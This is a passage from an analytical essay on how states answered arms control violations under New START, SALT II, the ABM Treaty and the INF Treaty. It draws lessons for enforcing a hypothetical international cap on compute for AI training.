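| 1 June | Stopped reporting changes in the status and location of missiles and launchers | Stopped its own reports on 28 February |
| 1 June | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas, denied pending applications and cancelled clearances for their aircraft | Refused American inspections since August 2022 |
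| 1 June | Withheld technical data from missile test flights | Refused to meet to agree which launches to cover |

The United States told Russia about the measures in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia complied. It kept to the limits on warheads, missiles and bombers. It also continued to announce missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989, which reduced the risk that either side would mistake a test for an attack. On 15 May it published its overall totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads, although these were only a small part of what it had withheld in March.

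American officials stressed that they could do all this without suspending the treaty themselves. Suspending it under Article 60 would have weakened their claim that Russia still owed them inspections and data.

The measures fit the legal tests well if the American account of the violations is right. They stayed within the same treaty, largely copied what Russia had done and were easy to undo. The last measure may not have needed a justification, because the State Department says the treaty did not require the United States to supply flight data unless both sides did.

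But the measures put little pressure on Russia. It had not asked to send an inspection team since February 2020, so losing the visas made almost no difference to it. Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* quotes an American official who said that Moscow had refused to change course in talks the week before 2 June. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, also gave the more modest aim of stopping Russia from benefiting from a treaty it would not obey. The measures could achieve that even if Russia did not change course.

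New START expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries had already used the one five-year extension that it allowed, and inspections never resumed. The United States had responded to the dispute about verification without immediately ending the limits. It is hard to know how much this response helped preserve them, because Russia had already promised to keep to the limits before the first American countermeasure, and both governments may have had other reasons not to expand their forces.

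### A promise or a treaty on AI

So far, A and B have only promised each other to respect the compute cap. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law". If A and B did not intend their promise to have legal force, neither breaks the law by exceeding the cap. A may legally resume large training runs after one weak alarm, or without any evidence, and need not give notice or keep its response proportional to what B did. The limits in SALT II had a similar status after the United States failed to ratify it.

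B's run breaks only a political promise and is not unlawful, so A cannot use it to justify breaking a legal obligation. If a trade treaty forbids A to block chip exports to B, the broken promise does not entitle A to block them as a countermeasure. A may still respond in kind, which would not be unlawful either, but its legal obligations may rule out other responses.

An agreement that states call political may still be legally binding. Under the Vienna Convention, its status depends on what the states agreed, whatever name they gave it. A government can also sometimes bind itself by a public declaration. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had done so when it announced an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. If A and B want a promise without legal force, they should state in writing that it is not legally binding.

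A binding treaty would give A more ways to respond, but A would have to show that B had violated it. The disagreement over whether post-training counts towards the cap resembles the air services dispute, in which the text also didn't address the crucial point. The arbitrators rejected the American claim that such changes of plane were always allowed. By two votes to one, they permitted the change in London only if the flights formed one continuous service. A would take a similar risk if it suspended the cap before anyone had settled what "train" meant. It could reduce that risk by proposing arbitration at the same time, as the United States did in 1978.

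A could also start with a smaller response than exceeding the cap. It might withhold data about its own computing sites until B admitted inspectors, much as the United States withheld data under New START. If B turned out to be innocent, A would have broken only a reporting rule and could supply the missing data. The mistake would be much harder to repair if A had trained a larger model instead.

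### When a limit protects everyone

A countermeasure excuses a violation only towards the state that broke the law first. This was not an obstacle under New START, which had only two parties, but it would be under a treaty with many. Suppose 40 countries accept the cap and B secretly exceeds it. If A responds by training a model above the cap, it also breaks its promise to the other 38, which have done nothing wrong. A can avoid this problem by withholding data from B alone.

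Article 60 offers a way around this. After a material breach of a treaty with many members, the others can suspend or end it if they all agree. A member specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Some treaties work only if everyone complies, so a material breach by one member radically changes the position of all the others. Under such a treaty, any innocent member can suspend its own obligations towards everyone. Disarmament treaties are the standard example, and a compute cap meant to prevent a race would probably qualify.

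The rules on countermeasures define an injured state in much the same way. Under a cap meant to prevent a race, all 39 innocent members could count as injured, even if none could measure its loss.

It is less clear which members are injured if the cap exists mainly to protect humanity from a dangerous model. A member with no AI industry might be in as much danger as A, but B's run would not change that member's ability to keep the treaty, since it had no large training runs to give up. That member could still invoke B's responsibility on behalf of the group and demand that B stop, promise not to repeat the violation, and repair the harm.

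International law has not settled whether a state may take countermeasures over a breach that did not injure it. The International Law Commission called the practice "embryonic", and Article 54 of its articles on state responsibility protects only the right to take "lawful measures", without defining which measures are lawful. The Commission did collect examples of states acting without having been injured, such as an American trade ban on Uganda in 1978 over atrocities against Ugandans. A worldwide AI treaty could settle the point by naming the measures that any member may take and the vote or finding required first.

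## The Reagan administration's proportionate responses and the end of SALT II limits

In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking its political promise to observe SALT II, the 1979 agreement that the US Senate never ratified, and of violating the ABM Treaty of 1972, which was legally binding. The administration spent a year designing proportionate responses to the SALT II violations and then abandoned that agreement's limits. It stayed in the ABM Treaty and kept demanding that the Soviet Union demolish an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the Soviets eventually did. Wilson (2025), in *Power and Peril in Reagan’s Last Cold War Chapter*, introduces the secret papers behind these decisions, which the State Department published in August 2025.

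### A promise with a condition

Reagan had campaigned against SALT II in 1980, but in 1982, just before the START talks on reducing nuclear arsenals began, he decided that the United States would not undercut the agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed "equal restraint". The Soviet Union again agreed to abide by it, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. American officials called the policy interim restraint because they hoped to replace it with a better agreement.

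SALT II limited each side to a total of 2,250 missile launchers and long-range bombers. At most 1,320 of these could be bombers armed with cruise missiles or launchers for missiles with several separately aimed warheads. Each side could introduce only one new type of intercontinental missile. A country near a limit had to scrap old weapons as it deployed new ones. When the United States launched a Trident submarine with 24 missiles, for example, it had to retire a Poseidon submarine with 16.

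Americans disagreed about who gained from this. The New Republic's *Why to Comply* (1985) pointed out that the Soviets had already reached the overall ceiling and were dismantling old weapons to stay under it, while the United States was far below it. The Heritage Foundation paper *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* (Holmes 1985) replied that by 1991 the United States would have to give up between 1,320 and 2,240 warheads, and the Soviets only about 558 missiles, 112 of them with multiple warheads. But these figures count American warheads and Soviet missiles. If the 112 carried ten warheads each, as the largest Soviet missiles did, the Soviets would have lost about 1,570 warheads, within the American range.

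The most important charge concerned the SS-25, a mobile intercontinental missile. Moscow had already declared the SS-24 as its one permitted new type, and said that the SS-25 was only a modernised SS-13. The agreement allowed such modernisation if the weight the missile could carry grew by no more than 5 per cent. Gertz (1986) reported that American intelligence put the increase at 50 per cent. The two sides agreed that the missile existed but disagreed about how much it differed from the SS-13.

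Washington also complained that the Soviets were encrypting telemetry, the data a missile radios back during a test flight. SALT II banned encryption that impeded verification. Encryption made the treaty's other limits harder to check, although it gave Moscow no extra weapons.

### What Moscow could still put right

Reagan's secret *National Security Decision Directive 173* of June 1985, now available from the Office of the Historian, set out how to respond to Soviet violations. If a violation could not be reversed, the United States would take proportionate steps to deny the Soviets its military benefit. If it could be reversed, the United States would prepare a response, give Moscow more time, and act only if Moscow did not correct the violation.

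The directive also told officials to look for responses that denied the Soviets the benefit of cheating, gave them a reason to stop and met a real American military need. The responses did not have to be the same kind of action as the violation, and "such tit-for-tat responses are less useful". This makes sense for many arms control violations. For example, putting an American radar in a forbidden place would not have made the United States any safer from the Soviet one.

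Reagan classed the SS-25 violation as irreversible because the Soviets had already tested the missile and begun to deploy it. He named Midgetman, a small American missile then in development, as a possible response. The Soviets could have stopped building SS-25s or destroyed the ones they had, but they could not undo what their engineers had learned from the flight tests, which is perhaps what the directive meant by "irreversible". Calling the whole violation irreversible left the Soviets no way to settle the most serious charge against them, so an American response could still offset the missile but could hardly encourage them to give it up.

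The United States had also added conditions for its continued restraint. Moscow now had to correct its violations, reverse its military build-up and negotiate seriously in Geneva, though only the first condition concerned compliance with the agreement. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, denied the violations and complained, "You are putting us on probation and setting yourself up as the Judge." Shultz reported the remark in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*.

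Reagan decided to keep to the limits for the time being. When a new Trident submarine put to sea later in 1985, the Navy dismantled the Poseidon submarine *Sam Rayburn* to make room for it. Meanwhile the Pentagon had until November to propose responses.

### Thirty options cut to four

The Pentagon reviewed nearly 30 options. *Letter From Secretary of Defense Weinberger to President Reagan* gave five criteria for choosing among them. A response had to be militarily significant, so that Moscow faced disadvantages it would have avoided by complying. It had to be affordable, and it had to show that the United States would not observe an agreement alone. Washington had to be able to reverse it if the Soviets returned to compliance. It also had to look like an answer to the violations rather than an attempt to recover defence funding that Congress had cut.

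The first criterion went further than Reagan's directive. It was punitive in Iklé's terms, whereas the directive's aim of denying Moscow the benefit of a violation was only restorative.

In December 1985 Weinberger recommended four measures, which together would cost about half a billion dollars.

| Measure | Estimated cost | Would it break SALT limits? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep two old Poseidon submarines | $334–400 million | Yes | Reagan retired both |
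| Replace 50 single-warhead missiles with stored three-warhead ones | $33 million | Yes | Reagan left it out of his decision |
| Encrypt data from American missile tests | Not yet known | Yes | Reagan kept the option open in secret |
| Do more research on defences against germ and chemical weapons | $120 million | No | Officials left it to the normal budget |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already objected. Crowe (1985), in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Crowe)*, wrote that the existing plan to modernise American nuclear forces already took past and likely future Soviet violations into account, so the best response was to fund that plan in full. He added that extra measures, even useful ones, must not take money from it, a sentence Weinberger underlined in his copy.

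If Crowe was right, the United States had offset the violations before it designed a response to them. Any further response would be a signal or a punishment, and the Pentagon would have to fund it from a budget that Congress was cutting.

Weinberger predicted that the Soviets would probably keep some old launchers they would otherwise have scrapped, so their forces would grow slightly, but he did not expect escalation. A large build-up would be expensive and gain them little, since they could already destroy the targets they cared about in the United States. This was a good argument against fearing a large build-up, but it also weakened the case for his own package. If many more Soviet weapons would make little difference, it is hard to see why two old submarines and 100 more American warheads would be militarily significant.

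### The argument in the Situation Room

A new Trident submarine, the *Nevada*, was due to begin sea trials on 20 May 1986. The United States would then have to scrap two more Poseidons or exceed the limits. Reagan's advisers met in late March to consider eight options, the Pentagon's four and four others. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Planning Group Meeting* record the discussion.

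John Whitehead, standing in for Secretary of State George Shultz, opposed any breach of the numerical limits because it would "start a process of escalation in responses". He saw no benefit in sending two old submarines back to sea or in adding 100 warheads to a stock of 7,000, and thought it would distress allies, cause trouble in Congress and raise doubts about whether Washington was serious about reducing arsenals. The State Department preferred measures that would respond directly to the Krasnoyarsk radar without breaking any treaty, such as better ways for American warheads to get past Soviet missile defences.

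Kenneth Adelman, head of the government's arms control agency, replied that the worst choice would be to publicise the violations and then do nothing. He wanted to declare SALT II dead and replace it with some other form of equal restraint. Weinberger opposed even that. He thought that the State Department's options were too expensive, and that they missed the point by staying within the treaties.

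They also disagreed about the facts. Whitehead said that the Soviets had respected the numerical limits, and that an American breach would give them an excuse to observe none. Adelman said the Soviets had exceeded the limit on total launchers for five years and were now over it by about 32, the equivalent of two Poseidon submarines. Holmes had put the excess at 250 or more. Reagan's directive of June 1985 had listed the Soviet total only as an unresolved concern. A proportionate response to an excess of 32 would surely differ from one to an excess of 250, but nobody at the meeting tried to settle the number.

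Reagan worried about "shooting ourselves in the foot" by paying to keep submarines at the end of their lives. He preferred the missile swap, because the public would understand taking good missiles out of storage. James Baker, the treasury secretary, called most of the options merely symbolic and asked why the United States needed symbolism now. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, answered that the next Trident would go to sea in May.

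They met again in mid-April, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. Shultz argued that the ceilings had made the Soviets dismantle launchers and that Moscow was better placed to expand if the ceilings ended. Crowe called the proposals "a wash" that might send a signal but would not change the military balance. Adelman saw an advantage in breaking a limit once and for all, since the government would otherwise have the same argument every year. Weinberger suggested putting the submarines in dry dock. Reagan thought everyone would understand that this took them out of service, but Shultz pointed out that it would still be a violation.

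### The 131st bomber

On 27 May, Reagan announced that the Navy would dismantle the two Poseidons after all, as it had long planned to do once their reactors ran down. In his public statement (Reagan Library, 1986), he said he would have kept them if they had been worth the money. Dismantling them would keep the United States within SALT II for a few more months. Late in the year, however, it would fit cruise missiles to its 131st B-52, exceeding the limit of 1,320, and this time it would scrap nothing to compensate. From then on it would plan its forces according to the Soviet threat and ignore the SALT limits.

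The secret version, the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 227*, also ordered the Pentagon to limit what Moscow could learn about important American weapons and to prepare to encrypt test data. It forbade public statements about these measures and discussion of them with foreign governments. The measures could help protect American weapons, but they could not give the Soviets a reason to stop encrypting their own data unless the Soviets knew about them.

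After a year of work, the administration broke the limit with a response that was not among Weinberger's four. Reagan let the Air Force continue fitting cruise missiles to B-52s, which it had been doing since 1981, two years before the first SS-25 test. This in-kind response was inexpensive, and Washington could have reversed it by scrapping a submarine. But the extra bomber did not specifically offset the SS-25, and Moscow had good reason to think that the United States would have wanted it anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Moscow unsurprised by US shift on SALT II* reported that Soviet officials had privately predicted the move for months, because they thought Reagan's military build-up was incompatible with the agreement.

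Reagan promised that, if the threat did not change significantly, the United States would not deploy more missile launchers and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union. He repeated these ceilings that summer in *National Security Decision Directive 236* (published by the Office of the Historian) and asked officials to study what other limits the two sides might adopt during negotiations.

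Neither ceiling restricted American plans much. The Soviet Union had more launchers and, by American estimates, over 9,000 warheads on its ballistic missiles, compared with the 7,000 American warheads Whitehead had mentioned. Converting a B-52 did not add to the launcher total, since the plane was already a bomber, and its cruise missiles did not count towards the warhead total. The ceilings would also rise if Moscow built more. They gave the Soviets some assurance that Washington was not seeking a larger arsenal than theirs, but little reason to reduce their own.

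In November officials considered scrapping one or two more submarines, which would have kept the country under the limit. They could have presented this as a way to save money, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Reagan's advisers unanimously rejected the idea. *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* recommended completing the bomber before NATO ministers met in December and leaving the announcement to the Defense Department, so that it would not look like a new decision. The plane landed at its base in Texas on 28 November. The Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* described a "storm of protest" from arms control supporters in Congress.

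### After the limits ended

Moscow had asked for a special meeting of the Standing Consultative Commission in July 1986, where it rejected Reagan's new framework for restraint as unfair. The violations continued. In early 1987 the American government reported that the Soviets were still deploying SS-25s and encrypting almost all the data from their missile tests. But Washington had lost its grounds for complaint under SALT II when it gave up the limits, and its annual compliance report no longer examined Soviet conduct under the treaty in detail.

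The allies' reaction is harder to judge. Shultz and Whitehead had expected them to be upset, and British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and NATO Secretary General Lord Carrington had written to Washington before the March meeting. Weinberger claimed that Carrington expected the United States to stop observing SALT II. Arms control with Moscow continued in any case, and in December 1987, a year after the bomber landed, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

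The Soviets also did not build up as critics had feared. In September 1990, when the two governments exchanged figures for the START treaty, the Soviet Union listed 2,500 launchers and bombers and 9,416 warheads on ballistic missiles. In the mid-1980s, Holmes's estimate had implied at least 2,500 launchers and bombers, and Reagan had spoken of more than 9,000 warheads. The comparison is rough because START had its own counting rules, but it makes a surge unlikely. Reagan's prediction that Soviet warheads would grow very significantly even under SALT II had also been too pessimistic. The United States listed 2,246 launchers and bombers and 8,210 warheads, so it had kept its promise to stay below the Soviet totals.

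Weinberger's forecast was therefore better than Whitehead's, though possibly for the wrong reasons. The Soviet economy was in trouble, and Gorbachev wanted deep arms cuts. Reagan had told his advisers in March 1986 that Moscow had more to gain economically from restraint. A richer or more ambitious rival might have used the American breach as the excuse Whitehead feared.

Soviet records suggest that the breach changed Moscow's plans less than the American debate beforehand had. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig (2013) found that in January 1987, two months after the bomber landed, Soviet planners were still considering a future in which both countries observed SALT II. They also considered one in which the Soviet Union would leave SALT II, but only after the United States had left the ABM Treaty.

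In July 1985, by contrast, the Soviet leadership had approved a large set of research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. The main cause was Reagan's missile defence plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which gave Soviet weapons designers a chance to ask for more money. But Podvig thinks that American talk of leaving SALT II also helped the designers, because it strengthened the impression in Moscow that the treaties were falling apart. Reagan had decided to stay within the SALT II limits only five weeks before the programmes were approved. The threat to end the limits may already have done some of the damage that the State Department expected from ending them.

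### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The United States had been raising the Krasnoyarsk radar with Moscow since July 1983. The ABM Treaty barred new early-warning radars from a country's interior, where they could help guide a missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar pointed across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty exempted.

That explanation was false, but Washington's was probably wrong too. American reports suggested that the Soviets might be preparing a nationwide missile defence. According to Hoffman's *The Glasnost tours* (2010), an internal CIA report concluded in June 1986 that the radar would close a gap in the early-warning network and that the Soviets had chosen the site for its transport links and to save money. *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk, draws on two former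 Soviet officials' account that the defence minister and the General Staff preferred a more convenient site because a legal one in the far north would have meant building in brutal weather with no infrastructure. The violation was deliberate, but its military value was much lower than the American reports implied.

Washington's position hardly changed for six years. It called the radar a violation, insisted that Moscow demolish it, and refused to conclude a treaty on strategic weapons until Moscow did. But it did sign the intermediate-range missile treaty while the radar was still standing.

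Soviet officials privately accepted the charge well before they admitted it. Hoffman cites a December 1986 memo in which a Communist Party adviser called the radar a violation. In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov brought members of the US Congress to the site, where the group took more than 1,000 photographs. The next month Gorbachev told Shultz that construction would stop for a year. Shultz replied that only dismantling the radar would be enough.

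Moscow wanted concessions in return. In a November 1987 memo, published by the National Security Archive as *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, six senior Soviet officials recalled repeated offers to mothball the radar if the United States did the same with its radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. The Soviets argued that these also broke the ABM Treaty because they were outside American territory. Washington said it was only modernising existing radars. The officials now suggested offering to stop all work at Krasnoyarsk for more than a year if the United States took similar measures with its radars in Britain and agreed to talks on its radars. As a last resort, they proposed dismantling the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. Moscow made a similar offer publicly in July 1988, according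 to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

### Whether to call it a material breach

That same month Reagan's advisers debated whether to declare the radar a material breach, which would have given the United States a legal basis for suspending the ABM Treaty. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* show that the Defense Department and the heads of the CIA and the arms control agency were in favour. Frank Carlucci, who had succeeded Weinberger, said that if Reagan did not act on such a clear violation, no later president would. Edwin Meese, the attorney general, compared the Soviets to a burglar who climbs in through a window and has still committed a crime even if he climbs back out.

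The State Department and the Joint Chiefs opposed declaring a material breach. Whitehead noted that the Soviets had stopped work on the radar and hinted that they might take it down, so the existing approach seemed to be working. The radar was still three or four years from operating. Max Kampelman, an arms negotiator, said that "material breach" would sound like the first step towards leaving the treaty, which almost nobody in the room wanted. The United States could already respond in any way that stayed within the treaty. Paul Nitze, another adviser, added that a declaration could entangle the United States in the dispute procedures of the Vienna Convention.

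Even supporters of the declaration had no response ready to accompany it. Colin Powell, by then the national security adviser, admitted that the government was "kind of short on programmatic responses", meaning military measures. A paper published by the Office of the Historian warned that officials would have to list everything they did not intend to do, which would make the declaration less credible.

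Reagan did not declare a material breach. In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, he instructed American negotiators to warn Moscow that a declaration might follow, to reject both a construction freeze and a trade for Thule and Fylingdales, and to ask the Soviets to demolish the buildings and blow up the foundations. The talks that August ended without agreement. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 January 1989, two days before leaving office, that there was no time left to declare a material breach.

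By then the dispute was largely about pride. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the Americans were determined to make the Russians lose face and the Russians were just as determined not to. Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had discussed gentler solutions in 1988, such as building a space facility on the site or issuing a joint statement supporting the ABM Treaty. In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to the new president, George Bush, that he would dismantle the radar without conditions. In October Shevardnadze told the Soviet legislature that the radar, a station as big as the Egyptian pyramids, had been an "open violation". Hoffman doubts his claim that the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out, because Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 memo. Demolition began in May 1990 (Los Angeles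 Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990), and the two countries signed START the following year.

### Pressure or Gorbachev

Patience appears to have worked at Krasnoyarsk, and retaliation appears to have failed over SALT II. Krepon gives the simplest account of how patience could have worked. Gorbachev wanted and needed a treaty reducing strategic weapons, and he gave up the radar because it stood in the way. On this view, Washington found a response that denied the Soviet Union something it valued without breaking any rule itself.

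Hoffman puts more weight on changes inside the Soviet Union, especially Velikhov's campaign against military secrecy. Podvig similarly argues that the Soviet leadership dropped its confrontational weapons programmes because its own priorities changed, and that SDI made agreement harder. Historians still disagree about Reagan's role. Wilson recommends William Taubman's biography of Gorbachev, which plays down the effect of the American military build-up, alongside competing accounts of Reagan's presidency.

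The timing partly supports Hoffman and Podvig. The United States made essentially the same complaint to three Soviet leaders, and only Gorbachev acted on it. But Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and his government was still asking for concessions in return in the summer of 1988. It dropped that demand after Washington had refused every trade. Gorbachev's policies probably explain why Moscow was willing to settle at all, while American persistence helps explain why it settled without getting anything in return. The two explanations also depend on each other, because withholding a treaty puts pressure only on a government that wants one.

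A supporter of Weinberger could answer that abandoning SALT II made the later threats over the radar more believable. Kampelman made a similar point in 1988, when he cited SALT II as proof that Washington took compliance seriously. The Soviet memo of November 1987 does not support this. It discusses American radars and the future of the ABM Treaty, but not SALT II or the bomber. However, it is only two pages long, and the officials who wrote it may have had other reasons for wanting a deal.

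The two violations were also very different. The SS-25 was a modern weapon that the Soviet armed forces wanted and were already deploying. The radar was unfinished and badly located, and although it had some use for early warning, it did the Soviets considerable diplomatic harm. Gorbachev might have given up the radar and kept the missile whatever Washington did. Encryption is a better comparison, because Moscow could have stopped it at any time. It did not do so in response to the 131st bomber, but START later banned most encryption of test data as part of a bargain that both sides wanted.

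Waiting also carried little risk at Krasnoyarsk. The radar would have taken years to finish, the Americans could watch it from space, and one radar would not have given the Soviet Union a working missile defence. Washington could therefore spend six years asking for its removal. If B's data centre is training a forbidden model, A may have about sixty days to respond.

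## The staged American response to Russia's 9M729 missile

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 lasted almost 32 years. During its last decade, Russia developed and deployed a missile that the treaty banned. The United States questioned Russia in private, accused it in public, reviewed military options, put sanctions on the missile's makers and finally withdrew from the treaty. The American response grew stronger over more than five years, but Russia never admitted the violation or gave up the missile.

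### A ban with an exception for testing

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all land-based missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet (Kühn and Péczeli, 2017, *Russia, NATO, and the INF Treaty*). Inspections ended in 2001, after which each side had to rely on its own satellites and other instruments.

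The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains three treaty rules that shaped the later dispute. A country could test a missile meant for ships or aircraft on land if it used a fixed launcher built only for tests. If one missile had a forbidden range, the ban covered every missile of that type. A cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, even if it had never flown that far in a test.

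The 9M729 is a Russian cruise missile launched from a ground vehicle. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (November 2018) describes two sets of tests that each looked innocent on its own. Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a missile meant for ships. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a short-range missile.

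Russia appears to have made this breach factually ambiguous on purpose. American officials noticed the tests in 2008 but could not tell at first that the missile was meant to be launched from land. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, later told Congress that Russia could well have been developing a legal missile for ships or aircraft. Some senators suspected that the Obama administration had also kept quiet about the missile to help New START through the Senate in 2010.

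Moscow's dislike of the treaty was well known. In 2007 Sergei Ivanov, who was defence minister until that year, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. Russia and the United States invited other countries to join the ban that year, but none did.

### Private questions and a public finding

The United States first raised the missile with Russia in May 2013, in private. This gave Moscow a chance to stop without admitting anything, as it had with an air-defence radar in the 1970s. The inquiry carried no penalty, and Russian officials replied that they had investigated and considered the case closed.

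In July 2014 the State Department published its finding that Russia had violated the INF Treaty. President Obama wrote to President Putin proposing talks on returning Russia to compliance. Publicity was supposed to embarrass Moscow and involve the European governments that the missile threatened, but the finding neither named the missile nor gave any evidence. Acton (2017), in *A Strategy for (Modestly Increasing the Chance of) Saving the INF Treaty*, reports that some senior officials wanted to release more, but intelligence agencies objected because doing so might expose their sources.

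That made it easy for Russia to deny the violation. When the two sides met in September 2014, the Russians complained that they had seen no proof. Coats thought they kept asking for details to find out how the United States had caught them, although an innocent government would have asked for the same details. The Russians also accused the United States of three violations of its own.

| American system | Russian accusation | American answer |
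|---|---|---|
| Target missiles for testing missile defences | They perform like banned missiles, and one flew about 1,000 km | The treaty allows old rocket stages for research, and the targets never carried weapons |
| Armed drones | They fit the treaty's definition of a cruise missile | They come back and land, so they are aircraft that carry weapons |
| Mk-41 launchers for missile defence in Romania and Poland | Navy ships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from the same kind of launcher | The land version lacks the software and equipment to do this |

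Russia's charge that American drones violated the treaty looks like a debating point. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said in 2019 that the drones had broken the treaty since 1999, according to the American Society of International Law. But Thielmann (2017), in *Can the INF Treaty Survive?*, notes that the United States had been using armed drones long before Russia objected to them. Russia's charge about the launchers was stronger, because the treaty did not require any visible difference between the land and ship versions and Russia had to rely on Washington's assurances about the software.

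### Military options that stayed on paper

In December 2014 Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the armed forces had studied what would happen if Russia deployed the missile. He described three kinds of military response: defences against cruise missiles, weapons that could destroy the Russian missiles before launch, and other weapons that would strengthen American or allied forces. Some of the options would have broken the treaty. The Department of War's *Russian Arms Control Violation Prompts Joint Staff Assessment* quotes him as wanting to avoid an "escalatory cycle" but warning that American actions would "make Russia less secure".

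This was the first threat to Russia's military position. By February 2015 the administration had postponed the measures to give diplomacy more time, according to Roll Call's *State Enforces Cold War Nuclear Arms Pact* (2015). In June, after newspapers reported that the United States might deploy new missiles in Europe, the Kremlin said it was paying close attention, and a member of the Russian parliament's defence committee said that Russia would have to retaliate. Russia reportedly tested its missile again in September.

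The administration then changed course. *U.S. Broadens Response on INF Treaty* (Reif, 2016) describes a December 2015 hearing at which McKeon no longer mentioned the three options. He listed exercises with allies, military equipment for central and eastern Europe, better air defences and the modernisation of American nuclear forces. The United States would make these investments "irrespective of Russia's decision to return to compliance", because Russia had also seized Crimea and was threatening its neighbours in other ways.

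These measures probably worried Moscow more than the public finding had, but they gave it no incentive to abandon the missile, since the American forces would stay in Europe either way. Jacek Durkalec, a Polish analyst whom Reif interviewed, made this objection, though he also thought the broader approach would spare NATO a divisive debate. Steven Pifer of the Brookings Institution was less concerned, because the next president could still add measures aimed at the missile. In 1985 Weinberger had insisted that any response to Soviet violations be reversible if Moscow complied. The Obama administration's plan for Europe did not meet that condition, though it may have been a sensible way to defend Europe.

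Gottemoeller told the same hearing that exposure had imposed "significant costs" and kept Russia from developing the missile freely. She and McKeon believed Russia had not yet deployed it, but the test programme had only just finished, so the missile may not have been ready.

In November 2016 the United States called a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for complaints, which had not met for at least 13 years. The meeting settled nothing, and the next month Russia moved a battalion equipped with the missile from the test site to an operational base. By then the United States had spent three and a half years on the dispute without imposing any penalty for the missile.

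### The package of December 2017

The Trump administration began with a review. *U.S. May Act on Russian INF Violation* (Tennis 2017) reports that Christopher Ford, a White House official, promised more than "another round of finger waving". On 29 November 2017, Ford publicly identified the missile by its Russian name, 9M729 (CSIS, *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*). Russia, which had not previously acknowledged that the missile existed, then said that it was real but could not fly as far as the Americans claimed.

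The package followed on 8 December, the treaty's thirtieth anniversary. It had three parts.

- Washington would keep talking to Moscow, including in the Special Verification Commission, which met again the following week.
- The Pentagon would begin research on an American land-based missile of the same range with a conventional warhead. The treaty banned testing, producing and owning such missiles but not research on them.
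- The government would impose economic measures on the organisations that made the 9M729.

Landay (2017), in *U.S. presses Russia to comply with nuclear missile treaty*, reported that the United States promised to end both the research and the economic measures if Russia returned to compliance. This was the first time the United States had combined a penalty aimed at the missile with a clear offer to lift that penalty. The package was also lawful, so it gave Russia no excuse to leave the treaty.

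But the American measures did Russia little harm. Congress authorised $58 million for the new American missile and for defences against the Russian one. On 20 December the Commerce Department's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2017), in the Federal Register, restricted exports to Novator, which designed the Russian missile, and Titan-Barrikady, which makes launchers. The State Department's *CAATSA Section 231(d) Defense and Intelligence Sectors* (2017) already listed both as Russian defence organisations under a separate sanctions law, so the new restrictions added little. The American missile was years away, and no ally had offered to host it.

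The Russian foreign ministry called ultimatums and sanctions unacceptable and said Russia would observe the treaty if the United States did. By late 2018 Russia had fielded several battalions of 9M729 missiles.

### Sixty days' notice

On 20 October 2018, just over ten months after the package, Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. He gave two reasons: Russia had violated it, and China, which had never joined, was building large numbers of the missiles it banned. Russia could do nothing about the second reason. If Moscow had believed the promise of December 2017, it now had grounds to think that Washington might leave even if Russia destroyed every 9M729.

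The allies had not expected this, and some had been less certain than Washington that Russia had violated the treaty. That October NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, would say only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment". On 4 December the NATO foreign ministers jointly declared for the first time that the missile broke the treaty, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. INF Treaty Termination Strategy Falls Short* (2018) records. The same day Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared a material breach and gave Russia 60 days to comply. During that time the United States would not test, produce or deploy any banned missile.

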